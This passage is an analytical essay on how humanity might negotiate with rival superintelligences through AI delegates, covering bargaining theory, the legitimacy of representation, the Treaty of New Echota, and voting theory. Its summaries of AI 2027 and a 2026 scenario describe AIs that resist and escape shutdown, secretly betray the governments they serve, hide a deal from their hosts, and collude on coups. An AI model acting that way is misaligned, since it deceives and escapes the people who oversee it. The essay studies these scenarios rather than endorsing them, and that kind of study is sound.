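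A rival can also profit from conflicts among humans. Suppose two factions dispute territory worth 60 units, and the stronger would win with probability 70 per cent. Military help from the rival would make the odds even, shifting 12 units of expected value to the weaker faction. The weaker faction would therefore offer the rival up to 12 units for its help, and the stronger would offer up to 12 units to prevent it. The rival can accept the higher offer. Since its help only moves territory between humans, humanity loses whatever the rival receives.

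A ruler can win one group's support at another's expense. *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) studies leaders who take wealth from some people and share part of it with others in return for their backing. It shows in theory that repeated dealings between the same people can do little to deter this. The University of Toronto's *Talking about Exploitation Through Racialization with Dan McGee* describes how planters in colonial Virginia responded after Black slaves, white servants and free labourers rebelled together in 1676 and 1677. The planters gave poor whites privileges over Black people to prevent another joint revolt.

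A rival can sometimes do better by approaching the stronger party first. Münster and Reisinger (2017), in *Sequencing bilateral negotiations with externalities*, studied one party that negotiates with two others in turn, and found that starting with the stronger creates the largest total gain. The party that chooses the order will start with the stronger if a deal with one harms the other, but often prefers to start with the weaker if a deal with one helps the other. A rival that wanted mining rights from two competing countries might therefore go to the stronger one first, even if it later supported the weaker one in a war.

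### Feeding distrust

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) argue that the phrase covers several mechanisms. They classify these using two standard games, each with an outside party that suffers if the players cooperate. In a stag hunt, each player does best if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does badly, so doubt about the other can lead both to choose the safe option. The asteroid example becomes a stag hunt if the rival offers each delegate 6. Each would keep 10 if both refused, but a delegate who refused alone would be left with 2, so accepting is safer.

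Their other game is a repeated prisoners' dilemma. Each player gains from cheating in any one round, so cooperation survives only if the players fear losing it in later rounds. Suppose two delegates have agreed to withhold computer chips from a rival. Each gets 10 per round while they cooperate. A delegate that cheats gets 14 in that round, but then the agreement collapses and both get 4 per round.

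The more patient the delegates are, the more the rival must pay to break this agreement. If they value each round at 90 per cent of the one before, cooperation is worth 100 to each delegate and cheating is worth 50, so a bribe has to exceed 50. If they value each round at half the one before, cooperation is worth 20 and cheating is worth 18, so a bribe of just over 2 is enough. Patience makes superintelligent delegates more expensive to bribe, provided that their principals are patient too, which a government facing an election in six months may not be.

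Posner and colleagues list bribes, penalties and sabotaging communication among the outsider's methods. In the chip example, instead of paying a bribe, the rival could threaten to take just over 5 from each patient delegate in every round in which they cooperated. If the delegates believed the threat and stopped cooperating, the rival would never have to carry it out. Sabotaging communication works best in a stag hunt, where players who want to cooperate may stop because they can no longer reassure each other.

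A rival might find it hard to mislead delegates that can inspect each other's code, but their principals can't do this and may be easier to mislead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional account of how superintelligence might arrive, shows this happening between the United States and China. American diplomats warn that China's leading AI is probably disloyal and propose a series of tests. China's leaders suspect a trick. They run the tests on their own computers, where the AI may already control security, and the AI passes. Lie detectors might have settled the question, but China would distrust any that American AIs built, and a disloyal Chinese AI could sabotage China's own.

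The Congress of Vienna shows how an outsider can use distrust that it didn't create. After Napoleon's defeat in 1814, Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia planned to decide Europe's main territorial questions among themselves. Charles-Maurice de Talleyrand, who represented France, had little to bargain with. But Russia wanted most of Poland and Prussia wanted all of Saxony, and Austria and Britain feared these gains would make Russia and Prussia too strong. Talleyrand supported Austria and Britain, and in January 1815 the three countries signed a secret treaty promising to defend one another. France joined the inner group of powers, and Prussia accepted only part of Saxony.

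The division didn't last. Napoleon returned to power in March 1815, found a copy of the secret treaty and sent it to the Russian tsar, hoping to break up the coalition. But the four powers, which had quarrelled when France seemed harmless, stayed united now that it looked dangerous again. A British-led army and a Prussian one defeated Napoleon at Waterloo in June. A rival that wants to divide human delegates may therefore need to avoid looking like a threat to all of them.

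Research on separatist movements suggests that a rival might make more offers to human delegates if they are divided, but that the resulting deals might be less likely to last. *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede* (2011) found that states made concessions to internally divided movements much more often than to united ones, and that the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to receive one. But concessions to united movements seemed to settle disputes better. Cunningham (2013), in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, found that divided movements were much more likely to end up in civil war, and attributed this to their difficulty making reliable promises and conveying what they want.

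A rival may not want humans to be divided. The political scientist Brenton Kenkel modelled a conqueror who demands tribute from several groups. According to a summary on the blog Duck of Minerva, the conqueror usually does better if the population is united, contrary to the maxim "divide and conquer". Groups that fight each other presumably have less to hand over. That would matter less to a rival that wanted only the land or energy humans control, rather than what they produce.

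### A scenario in which a rival courts dozens of governments

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, published in January 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes many of these tactics in a single story. It is a variation on *AI 2027*. Three American companies are close together in the race to build powerful AI, and a Chinese company is trying to catch up. The US government decides that one company's best system, Agent-4, probably has goals opposed to those of humans, and orders the company to shut it down. Agent-4 survives outside the company's control. Its ally is Deep-2, China's leading AI, which is secretly disloyal to China. The only loyal AI at this level is Elara-3, which serves the United States.

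Agent-4 then contacts the leaders of several dozen countries. It says that the United States rejected it for refusing to be a tool of American dominance. It admits that the leaders have reason to distrust it, but argues that they should distrust the United States even more, because an American superintelligence would leave them permanently dependent. It promises that they can watch what it does and turn it off if they run it on their own computers, and warns that countries that accept will leave behind those that decline. It also mentions personal and political gain to leaders who might be tempted.

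The United States responds by threatening any country that hosts Agent-4 with trade restrictions and the expulsion of its diplomats. It also makes a better offer, setting aside 15 per cent of its AI computing power for countries that let American inspectors check their large data centres, and giving them access to Elara-3. Its closest allies also get votes on a few of the most important decisions about AI. All of these allies and some other countries accept. More than a dozen others, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse the inspections and begin to use Agent-4.

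Agent-4's offer resembles the one in Segal's model, because each country's position without Agent-4 gets worse as others accept. The American offer doesn't remove this pressure, because a country that takes it still depends on the United States for computing power, and only the closest allies get a vote. Agent-4 therefore only has to persuade governments that they would be worse off relying on Washington, not that Agent-4 is trustworthy.

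As Agent-4 gains influence over its hosts' armed forces, Iran attacks an American-owned data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, so they open secret talks with Elara-3. Although they would probably lose a war, they ask for most of the resources in space. Elara-3 agrees because a war would kill many people and, like the humans it serves, it prefers a smaller certain share to a gamble. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent, Agent-4 25 per cent, and Elara-3 25 per cent for the United States and its allies.

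Nash's rule can produce such a lopsided split only if the stronger side is very afraid of war. Suppose the American side would win with probability 70 per cent, and the two rivals act as one party and lose nothing they value by fighting. If the American side counts war's damage as a loss of 20 units out of 100, the rule gives it 60. Its share falls to 25 only if it counts the damage as a loss of 90, which would make war worse for it than peace with no share of space.

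Elara-3 tells the White House about the whole agreement. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their hosts only about a public arms control treaty. The three AIs design a new system to enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space. Decades later, Elara-3 helps overthrow China's government, which discovers too late that its own AI had betrayed it. Humanity keeps a quarter of space, under a world government led by the United States.

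Most of the countries that Agent-4 courts have no loyal delegate of their own. The story therefore suggests that a loyal AI serving only some of humanity leaves the rest open to a rival's offers, but it isn't a clear example of many delegates failing. Agent-4's offer might have been less attractive if a single delegate had really represented those countries, or if each had had its own loyal delegate.

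### China's fate in *AI 2027*

The more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains a simpler version of the same deal. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, secretly tells its American counterpart, Safer-4, that it doesn't care about China and would betray the country for little in return. Safer-4 is loyal to its American principals. Because Safer-4 and its principals are together stronger than DeepCent-2 and China, Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 replace China's government with one friendly to the United States, in return for a few per cent more of the resources.

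In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Safer-4 reports all of this accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about a peace treaty. The two systems design an AI that enforces both the treaty and the secret deal. In 2030, the Chinese government falls in a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years.

In both stories, a loyal AI makes a bargain at the expense of humans it doesn't represent. Safer-4's goal is a future for Americans and their allies, so it doesn't betray anyone it serves. Better alignment wouldn't remove this danger of separate deals, because an AI can be completely loyal to one faction and still help a rival get rid of another.

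The loyal side gets most of space in *AI 2027* but only a quarter of it in the January 2026 scenario. The later scenario made the race between companies closer, had Agent-4 resist its shutdown, and changed several smaller assumptions, so the difference shouldn't be attributed to Agent-4's success with foreign governments. Its author also chose the version in which the deal holds partly because it was easier to model, and borrowed the idea of a treaty-enforcing AI from *AI 2027*. Scenarios like these illustrate how a tactic might work without testing whether it would.

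### When rivals compete for humans

Division can also weaken the rivals. If several superintelligences want something that humans control, humans may get better terms by choosing among them. Thompson, whose economic model appeared earlier, shows how this could restrain even an AI that gives no weight to human welfare.

In the model, each AI is strong enough to take whatever it wants from the humans in its own area, but it can't take from the other AIs. It can steal everything now or take a smaller amount, which Thompson calls skimming. If it steals, some humans move their productive capacity to a competitor that takes less. Let S be what the AI gets by stealing in the first period, s what it gets in each later period after humans leave, and T what it gets per period by skimming. If it values each period at δ times the one before, it will skim rather than steal when

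δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left-hand side is the value of the income the AI would lose next period by stealing, and the right-hand side is the immediate gain from stealing. If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 2, the AI skims as long as δ is at least 1/2. Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient, because a system that can be backed up has no natural lifespan.

Competition makes the AI take less, but humans still lose something in every period. It also works only if humans can move to an AI that takes less. If all the AIs take the same amount, threatening to leave gives humans no leverage, and Thompson accepts that they lose their exit if the AIs collude. If there are many AIs and each has only a weak hold on human output, none may expect to benefit from that output in future, so each has reason to take as much as it can now. Thompson treats this as worse for humans than rule by a single AI with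 a lasting interest in what they produce.

These benefits come from competition among the rivals, so they don't require humans to be divided. A single delegate could also invite offers from several rivals and accept the best one. It could use Segal's method against them, paying one rival to leave an alliance and then offering the next much less. Several delegates could do the same, but the rivals could also play them off against each other.

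The main objection is that rivals with different goals may prefer to ally against humans. If two rivals split 100 units equally with a human delegate, they get about 33 each, but if they exclude the delegate, they get 50 each. This incentive doesn't depend on the rivals liking each other. In the January 2026 scenario, Agent-4 and Deep-2 each plan to betray the other if they ever become able to take over alone. AI Futures Project explains that they cooperate because neither can take over without the other, and each would probably end up powerless against the United States if it acted alone.

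People who make this objection often add that powerful parties can negotiate with each other faster and in more detail than with anyone weaker. A small nation that tries to play two empires off against each other may find that they have already shared what it told them. But colonial powers often fought each other, and Native American nations sometimes gained from their choice of ally, although many lost their land in the end. The argument is also weaker against superintelligent delegates, which could negotiate as quickly as the rivals and understand them equally well.

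If the delegates are equals, the rivals might not side with each other. Suppose two rivals and one human delegate are bargaining, and any two of the three can impose a division of 100 units. If the rivals agree to take 50 each, the delegate can offer one of them 60 and keep 40. The rival left out can then offer the delegate 50 and keep 50. The party left out can break up any pair, so a conflict between the rivals' goals and human goals doesn't by itself determine who allies with whom.

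The bidding stops when two of the parties make a binding agreement, so the ability to commit quickly may matter more than shared values. A single human delegate could make a binding offer to one of the rivals as soon as it saw the opportunity. Several delegates would first have to agree on the offer and on what each would give up, unless they had settled this in advance through the kind of pledges discussed later. While they negotiated, the rivals could reach an agreement with each other.

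## What would entitle one AI to speak for everyone?

An AI can have the power to bargain for humanity without having legitimacy, which is the right to speak for others and to bind them. If an AI gives up mining rights on the Moon in humanity's name, people who had no part in the decision can reasonably ask why it binds them. The answer depends on who authorised the AI, whom it answers to, and whether the people it binds could have refused. An AI can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, if every adult on Earth voted for a delegate that nobody could later dismiss, it would be authorised but would answer to no one.

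### Authorisation, accountability and refusal

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes treats representation as a matter of authorisation. He calls the representative an "actor" and the person who owns the actor's words and deeds the "author" (chapter 16). An agreement that the actor makes within its commission binds the author as if the author had made it, but an agreement that goes beyond the commission does not. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone. Anyone who deals with a representative without knowing what authority it has does so at their own risk. A rival that wanted a binding deal with humanity would therefore need to check a delegate's mandate as well as its code.

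Hobbes also explains that a crowd can act as one person by having a single representative, even if its members disagree with one another. But every member has to consent to that representative, which for humanity would mean more than eight billion separate consents. Chapter 18 describes an easier route. People only have to agree unanimously to accept whoever the majority chooses, and that choice then binds even those who voted against it.

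Hobbes's ruler makes no agreement with the subjects, so it can't break one, and they have no right to dismiss it. Hanna Pitkin objected in *The Concept of Representation* (1967) that if authorisation is all that matters, anything a representative does afterwards counts as representing. She found the opposite theory, that a representative is someone who must answer to others at the end, just as empty, because it sets no standard for how the representative should act in the meantime. Pitkin argued that representing people means acting in their interests and being responsive to them. Representatives can use their own judgement, but they owe people a good explanation for going against their wishes.

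That standard would be hard to apply to a superintelligent delegate. It might understand people's interests better than they do, so it could explain every disagreement as their mistake. It would also be far more persuasive than any human, so people could accept its explanation even if it were wrong. They would need an independent way to check the explanation, such as another AI with no stake in the deal.

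In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), a paper about bodies such as the World Trade Organization, Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane argue that accountability requires standards, information about whether an institution meets them, and someone able to penalize it if it doesn't. It also matters who holds the institution to account. In their example, the World Bank was fairly accountable for a long time, but mainly to the countries that gave it the most money. An AI delegate could likewise be accountable to the government that built it while making agreements that bind everyone else.

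Buchanan and Keohane propose that a legitimate global institution must have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, keep to its own procedures and aims, and be open enough for outsiders to challenge it. They don't think the consent of governments is enough, because many governments don't represent their people and weak ones are often in no position to refuse. They don't require a world democracy, because the conditions for one don't exist, but the institution must compare well with the feasible alternatives. A flawed AI delegate might meet their standard in an emergency and stop meeting it once people could set up a better one.

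Knowing what people want doesn't give an AI permission to act on it, just as a stranger who knows exactly what house you want has no right to buy it with your money. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) proposes creating a "universally legitimate will of humanity signal", a public record of what people want after deliberation, which institutions and AIs could use. It defines the will of humanity as the set of every person's considered preferences about possible futures, and leaves open how to combine them into one decision. Even if the record were perfect and there were an agreed way to combine the preferences in it, someone would still have to authorise a particular AI to make promises based on it.

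### Can the other side choose who represents you?

Andrew Rehfeld (2006) separated the question of who is a representative from the question of who ought to be one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, Rehfeld's general theory holds that someone is a representative if the relevant audience accepts them as one. The audience applies its own rules, which may be unfair, and the people represented may have no say in them. Rehfeld wanted his theory to explain how a dictator's ambassador represents a country at the United Nations even though nobody in the country chose the dictator.

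China's seat at the United Nations is a good example. The government that lost the mainland in 1949 and moved to Taiwan kept the seat until 1971, when the General Assembly voted to remove it. Other governments thus decided who would speak for several hundred million people. Saward similarly argues in *Liminal representation* that people who appoint themselves to speak for others become representatives only if someone recognises them.

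In a negotiation among superintelligences, many of those deciding which AI to recognise as humanity's representative would be humanity's rivals. Suppose several AIs claim that role, and one would settle for 20 per cent of the resources in space while another insists on 40. If the rivals' recognition is enough to make an AI the representative, they will recognise the first. This is worse than the separate deals described earlier, because one faction's AI could give up everyone's share, whereas a delegate in those deals gave up only what its own principal controlled.

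The rivals could not always choose the signatory that demands the least. If a deal requires humans to do something, such as shut down their weapons factories, the rivals need a delegate whose promises humans will keep. If they recognised an impostor instead, the factories would stay open. But this protects humans only when the rivals need their cooperation. If the rivals can take what the agreement gives them without human help, the signature serves mainly as an excuse, or as a way to persuade other AIs not to interfere.

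### The Treaty of New Echota

The United States used a signature in this way in 1835. It wanted the Cherokee Nation to give up its land in the south-east and move west of the Mississippi River. John Ross, the principal chief, and most of the Cherokee opposed this. A smaller group, led by Major Ridge, his son John Ridge and the newspaper editor Elias Boudinot, had come to think removal was unavoidable and that they should get the best terms they could.

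In February 1835, two delegations, one led by Ross and the other by John Ridge, arrived in Washington, each claiming to represent the Cherokee Nation. The American negotiator, John Schermerhorn, reached a provisional agreement with Ridge's delegation in March. The text, *Agreement with the Cherokee, 1835*, made the articles "utterly invalid" until the Cherokee people approved them. A full council of the nation rejected them that October, and even Ridge and Boudinot went along with the majority.

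*The Cherokee Nation of Indians* (Royce, 1887) reports that Schermerhorn had already suggested signing a treaty with part of the nation and forcing the rest to comply. President Andrew Jackson opposed this and wanted a treaty that could pass "the test of the most rigid scrutiny". But Schermerhorn then called a new council for December at New Echota, in Georgia. The official text, *Articles of a Treaty*, records that the commissioners gave notice they would treat anyone who stayed away as having agreed to whatever the council did.

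The October council had authorised Ross's delegation to negotiate, and the delegation went to Washington to do so, although the government had warned that it would not receive them there. Before Ross left, a guard arrested him, held him for some time without charge, and seized his papers. The ethnologist James Mooney adds that the same guard had shut down the national newspaper a few days earlier.

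Schermerhorn himself estimated that 300 to 500 men, women and children came to New Echota. William Davis, an army major sent by the government to enrol the Cherokee for removal, put the number at no more than 300, including at most 100 voters. A census that year counted 16,542 Cherokee in the region, so even the highest estimate is 3 per cent of them. Twenty men signed the treaty on 29 December, and Mooney notes that no officer of the Cherokee Nation was there. The signers gave up all the nation's land east of the Mississippi for five million dollars and land in what is now Oklahoma, and the Cherokee had two years to leave.

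Boudinot defended the signing in a pamphlet, arguing that if a hundred people can't see the destruction that awaits them, fifty others may do "what the majority would do if they understood their condition". A superintelligent delegate could make the same argument, perhaps with better reason, since it might really foresee a disaster that its principals could not. But the Cherokee had heard the case for a treaty and rejected one two months before the signing, so the signers were overruling the nation's decision.

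Ross brought the Senate two protests, one with 3,250 signatures and the other with 12,714. The total of 15,964 is over 96 per cent of the census figure, so if the signatures were genuine, many must have been made on behalf of children. Davis wrote to the Secretary of War that the paper was "no treaty at all" and that at least nine tenths of the Cherokee would reject it. According to the National Park Service's *Cherokee Relations with US Government Before Removal*, the senators knew that no official representative had signed. They ratified the treaty on 18 May 1836 by 31 votes to 15, according to the congressional vote database Voteview. Treaties need a two-thirds majority, so one supporter voting against it would have defeated it.

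Jackson had stopped recognising any Cherokee government in the east even before the vote. Afterwards, the federal government forbade councils to meet to discuss the treaty, according to Mooney's *Myths of the Cherokee*. In 1838, the Senate set aside another protest from Ross by 36 votes to 10. Only about 2,000 Cherokee had moved by then. Seven thousand soldiers rounded up the rest, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The Treaty That Forced the Cherokee People from Their Homelands*. The Cherokee Nation says some 4,000 people, about a quarter of the population, died in the camps or on the journey. It still holds that the signers had no authority under its law. In June 1839, Cherokee opponents of the treaty killed Boudinot and both Ridges.

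Under Hobbes's rule, the treaty would have bound only the twenty signers. Under Rehfeld's theory, the signers did represent the Cherokee Nation, because the relevant audience, the United States, accepted them. Ross could complain only to the government that had benefited from the signature. To avoid Ross's position, humans would have to establish who could sign for them before the negotiations began, and their delegates would have to refuse to honour anyone else's signature.

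The United States could impose the treaty by force, which a rival couldn't easily do to delegates of equal strength. Even so, unauthorised agreements can be hard to undo. The Cherokee Nation later based its claims to its western land and to self-government on the treaty that most of its people had rejected. Having lost their old homes, they had good reason to insist on what they had been promised in exchange.

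### Who may reply to a signal from space?

No treaty specifies who may speak for humanity as a whole. The closest thing to a rule comes from astronomers who search for intelligent life beyond Earth. The International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), dated 1 June, replaces a 2010 version. Under its seventh principle, after a confirmed detection, researchers should take part in international consultations on whether to reply and what to say. The consultations should take place through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies, and "no reply should be sent" before they are complete.

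The principle has two large gaps. It doesn't cover messages people send into space before anyone has detected a signal. It also specifies whom to consult but leaves the procedure for deciding to a separate agreement. No such agreement exists yet, although the academy's committee drafted protocols on replying in 1995 and presented them to a United Nations committee in 2000 (*SETI Post Detection Protocols Progress Towards a New Version*, 2025).

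Cooper (2026) points out in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI, deepfakes and social media?* that the principles for responding to an alien detection have no legal standing to forbid anything, so anyone with a powerful enough transmitter could reply. Michael Garrett, the new version's lead author, told Cooper that scientists are no better placed than anyone else to decide what should happen after a discovery. Similarly, being able to build an AI delegate gives a company no special right to choose what the delegate asks for.

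The astronomers' rule makes silence the default, which suits a conversation in which each reply might take decades to arrive. Silence would be a much worse default for a delegate, because while humans consulted one another, rivals could divide the available resources among themselves, and a faction with its own AI could make a deal in everyone's name. A similar rule for delegates would need a quick procedure that people had agreed on beforehand. It would also need the support of everyone able to build a delegate, because a single defector could make such a deal.

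### Objections to a single delegate

No world electorate exists to choose a delegate for humanity. Governments could choose one for their citizens, but many of them were never elected, and one vote per country would give Iceland as much say as India. The best reply, which follows Hobbes, is that people need to consent only to the rules for choosing, instructing and dismissing the delegate, not to each deal. But someone would have to approve those rules, and any vote on who that should be would need rules of its own. One way out is to borrow Buchanan and Keohane's test, which compares an institution with the feasible alternatives. A procedure may be legitimate enough to start with if most people can accept it, it is better than letting the strongest faction decide, and people can amend it later.

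Permanent minorities are harder to satisfy. Losing a vote is easier to accept if you might win the next one. If the same 60 per cent of people win every vote, the other 40 per cent have the right to vote but no influence. A bargain that divides the resources of space might happen only once, so the losers might never get another chance. Some ways of combining people's values can reduce this problem, but a minority also needs some assurance that the majority won't trade away things the minority can't do without.

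Vetoes can provide that assurance, but giving everyone a veto on everything would make agreement nearly impossible. Hobbes warned that a representative body whose members can each block the rest often becomes "a mute Person", unable to act when it matters most. The United Nations has 193 member states. If each had a veto, a rival that wanted no deal would need to bribe only one of them. Even without bribery, if each state independently had a 99 per cent chance of approving a given deal, the chance that all would approve it would be only about 14 per cent.

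If a state could use its veto only to protect basic interests, such as its people's survival or their access to food and water, far fewer deals would be at risk. If each state's chance of approving a deal rose to 99.9 per cent, the chance that all 193 would approve it would rise to about 82 per cent. Someone would have to judge whether a deal threatened a basic interest, because otherwise any state could claim that it did whenever it wanted better terms. That judge would have considerable power over the delegate.

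In Thompson's economic model, discussed earlier, a selfish AI treats people tolerably because they might leave. A single delegate for humanity would face no such threat, since people can sometimes move away from a government they dislike but cannot leave humanity. They could keep some ability to refuse if the delegate's mandate were narrow. Hobbes distinguishes representatives with unlimited authority from those who have authority only for certain purposes, and says that what the latter do outside those purposes does not count as the act of the people they represent. A delegate might be authorized to negotiate over space and over weapons that endanger everyone, but not over land, taxes or religion on Earth. Konya and colleagues similarly suggest that the will of all humanity is a suitable guide for systems that affect everyone, and that the will of the people affected is a better guide for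 other systems.

A narrow mandate can also get humanity better terms. In the earlier example of a war over 100 units, the delegate could expect 20 from fighting and the rival 60, and Nash's rule gave the delegate 30. Suppose humanity forbids the delegate to accept less than 35, and the rival can verify this. The rival would still rather have 65 than fight for an expected 60, so it accepts. But if the minimum were 41, the rival could get at most 59 from a deal and would prefer to fight. The rival or its makers could also set a minimum. If the rival's minimum were 70 and the delegate's were 35, no deal would be possible, because the two add up to 105.

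Some commitments would last long after the people who authorised them had died. This is partly why a delegate is useful, because rivals will concede more for a promise that humans can't take back. But permanence also stops people from correcting mistakes, and it binds children and future generations who never consented. Hobbes allows guardians to act for children, who can disown what was done for them if they later judge it unreasonable. They could not disown a permanent division of the galaxies. Humans could insist on clauses that reopen an agreement after a fixed time, or require much broader approval for anything irreversible. Either would weaken their bargaining position. If a rival would give 40 per cent of the resources for a permanent deal and 35 per cent for one that humans could reopen, humans would give up 5 per cent of the resources to let later generations decide for themselves.

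In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as the area under one government grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states that would prevent war among its members without ruling them. A delegate that only negotiates with outsiders is closer to this federation than to the universal monarchy. It would need power over the people it represents only if it enforced its own deals. Those who want a single delegate can therefore answer Kant by leaving enforcement to governments, provided that the rivals trust governments with it.

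These replies make a single delegate easier to defend, but a delegate that must consult, respect vetoes and reopen its agreements is slower and less able to commit. It may lose deals that an unaccountable one would get. How much of that loss people should accept depends partly on the stakes. If failure to reach a deal meant extinction, a delegate with very poor credentials might still be better than none. However, this gives anyone who wants to speak for humanity without permission a strong reason to claim that the stakes are that high.

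### Would several delegates be more legitimate?

Several delegates could rely on institutions that already exist. An elected government has a recognised right to make treaties for its citizens, who can vote it out if they dislike the result. If each such government had its own delegate, nobody would need to create a world electorate, and people could at least hope to move to a country with a better delegate. A dictatorship's delegate would have a much weaker claim to speak for the country's people, because even a perfectly loyal delegate would be loyal to the dictator.

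The larger problem is that many people would have no delegate at all. If only the United States and China had delegates, nearly four fifths of humanity would be unrepresented. Companies with their own AIs wouldn't represent the rest, because they would serve their owners or customers. Minorities whose government ignores them and stateless people would also have no delegate, even if the country they live in had one.

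An agreement about who may use the Sun's energy binds everyone who needs sunlight, including people who had no delegate. In *AI 2027*, the American AI faithfully serves Americans and their allies while helping to overthrow China's government. American voters may well have authorised it to negotiate for them, but they could not give it the authority to decide who governs China. So a delegate's legitimacy depends on whom its agreements bind as well as whom it serves. Having several delegates makes it easier for each to have permission from its own principal, but doesn't by itself help people who have no delegate.

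Bargaining theory shows how much people who already have delegates could lose if a single delegate served everyone. Suppose that two delegates, who together serve a fifth of humanity, share 100 units with one rival under a unanimity rule. Each party gets about 33, so the represented fifth gets 67 and the rest of humanity gets nothing. A single delegate serving everybody equally would get only 50 for humanity, but 40 of that would go to the four fifths who previously got nothing. The represented fifth would fall from 67 to 10, so it would be very unlikely to agree to a single delegate.

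The two delegates might agree to unite if the rival needed only one of them. As calculated earlier, they would then get about 33 together if they bargained separately and 50 if they united, so uniting would leave about 17 to share with others. But the represented fifth would insist on at least the 33 it could get alone. The other four fifths would get at most 17, which is an eighth as much per person. The resulting single delegate could claim to speak for everyone, and its principals could truthfully say that everyone had gained. But it would have reached its terms through the consent of those who were strong enough to refuse, which is what Buchanan and Keohane object to in relying on the consent of states.

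The alternative is to give the unrepresented a delegate of their own. Countries without a superintelligence could share a delegate, or the United Nations could appoint one for people whom no government represents. Laura Montanaro (2012) argued that even people who appoint themselves to speak for a neglected group can have some democratic legitimacy, if the group can endorse them and hold them to account. An AI that a charity set up for refugees might meet that test if refugees could instruct and dismiss it.

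Such a delegate would also need something to bargain with. The Treaty of New Echota entitled the Cherokee to a delegate in the House of Representatives "whenever Congress shall make provision for the same", and the Cherokee Nation was still campaigning for that seat in 2022. It had a written right to representation but no way to make the United States honour it. A delegate for the world's poorest people could have the same problem unless the stronger delegates refused to sign agreements without it, or gave it control of computing power that they needed.

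## Can one delegate serve people who want and believe different things?

Even if everyone accepted a single delegate and agreed on who could instruct it, it would still have to decide what to give up when people disagree. Suppose a rival will make peace in exchange for places to mine in space. The belt group, 60 per cent of humanity, mainly wants to keep the asteroid belt's metals. The Moon group, the other 40 per cent, regards the Moon as sacred. The rival will accept any of three deals. The table shows what each deal is worth to each group, on a scale where failing to reach a deal is worth zero.

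| What humanity gives up | Worth to the belt group | Worth to the Moon group |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 10 | 0 |
| The far side of the Moon and a little of the belt (the mixed deal) | 9 | 5 |
| The belt | 6 | 10 |

### Why voting isn't enough

In a majority vote, the belt group would win and humanity would give up the Moon, leaving the Moon group no better off than with no deal. Other voting rules have problems too. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking. He set four conditions that are hard to object to and proved that no rule meets them all. The rule must work whatever rankings people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, that option must rank higher overall. The order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. No single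 person's ranking may always prevail.

A rival could exploit whichever condition a delegate's rule broke. For example, majority votes between pairs of deals can form a cycle. If a third of people rank three deals A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A delegate that always followed the majority would pay the rival a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B. It would then have paid three fees for the deal it started with.

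Giving points for each place in the ranking avoids circles, but then an offer that nobody wants can change the result. If the belt group has three voters for every two in the Moon group, and the only choices are to give up the Moon or the belt, giving up the Moon wins by three votes to two. The rival then adds a third offer, in which humanity gives up both the belt and Mars. The belt group ranks this last, but the Moon group ranks it second, because it saves the Moon. With two points for first place and one for second, giving up the belt gets 7 points, giving up the Moon gets 6, and the new offer gets 2. The rival therefore gets the belt by adding an offer that both groups rank below giving up the belt alone.

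Combining opinions in stages can also change the result. If nine people vote in three groups of three, four of them can beat the other five by holding two of the three votes in two of the groups. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) proves that no rule for combining rankings can respect unanimous preferences, treat all people and all options alike, and be consistent when representatives stand in for groups. A delegate that took one ranking from each country could therefore reach a different answer from one that asked everybody directly.

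Arrow's theorem doesn't make every collective choice arbitrary. If the options lie on a single scale, such as how much territory to give up, and everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, majority preferences don't form a cycle. The theorem also applies only to rules that use nothing but rankings, and rankings don't show that the belt group would lose little by accepting the mixed deal while the Moon group would gain a lot.

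### Adding up what people want

Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that shows how people's preferences can be combined when we know how strongly they want things. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains how the theorem applies to an AI. If each person and the AI have consistent preferences, including preferences between gambles, a utility function can represent each one's preferences. If the AI also prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, its utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, as in Hibbard's formula.

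The weights are fixed, but the theorem doesn't determine what they are, and choosing them means choosing which group makes the sacrifice. In the example, if the belt group has a total weight of w and the Moon group has 1 − w, giving up the Moon scores 10w, the mixed deal scores 5 + 4w, and giving up the belt scores 10 − 4w. The delegate should give up the belt if w is below 62.5 per cent, take the mixed deal if w is between 62.5 and 83.3 per cent, and give up the Moon if w is above 83.3 per cent.

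Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial person would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone. Equal weights give the belt group 60 per cent of the total, and with that split the delegate agrees to give up the belt, the deal the majority likes least. But equal weights mean little until people agree on how to compare one person's utility with another's. If the belt group's utility numbers were doubled, the same weights would favour the mixed deal. Nash's rule avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on the units of utility.

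Each group would also have a reason to exaggerate how much it cared, and some people may be unable to express how much they care as a number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's values can be impossible to measure on one scale. Someone who holds the Moon sacred might refuse to name any number of asteroids that would make up for losing it.

### When people disagree about what will happen

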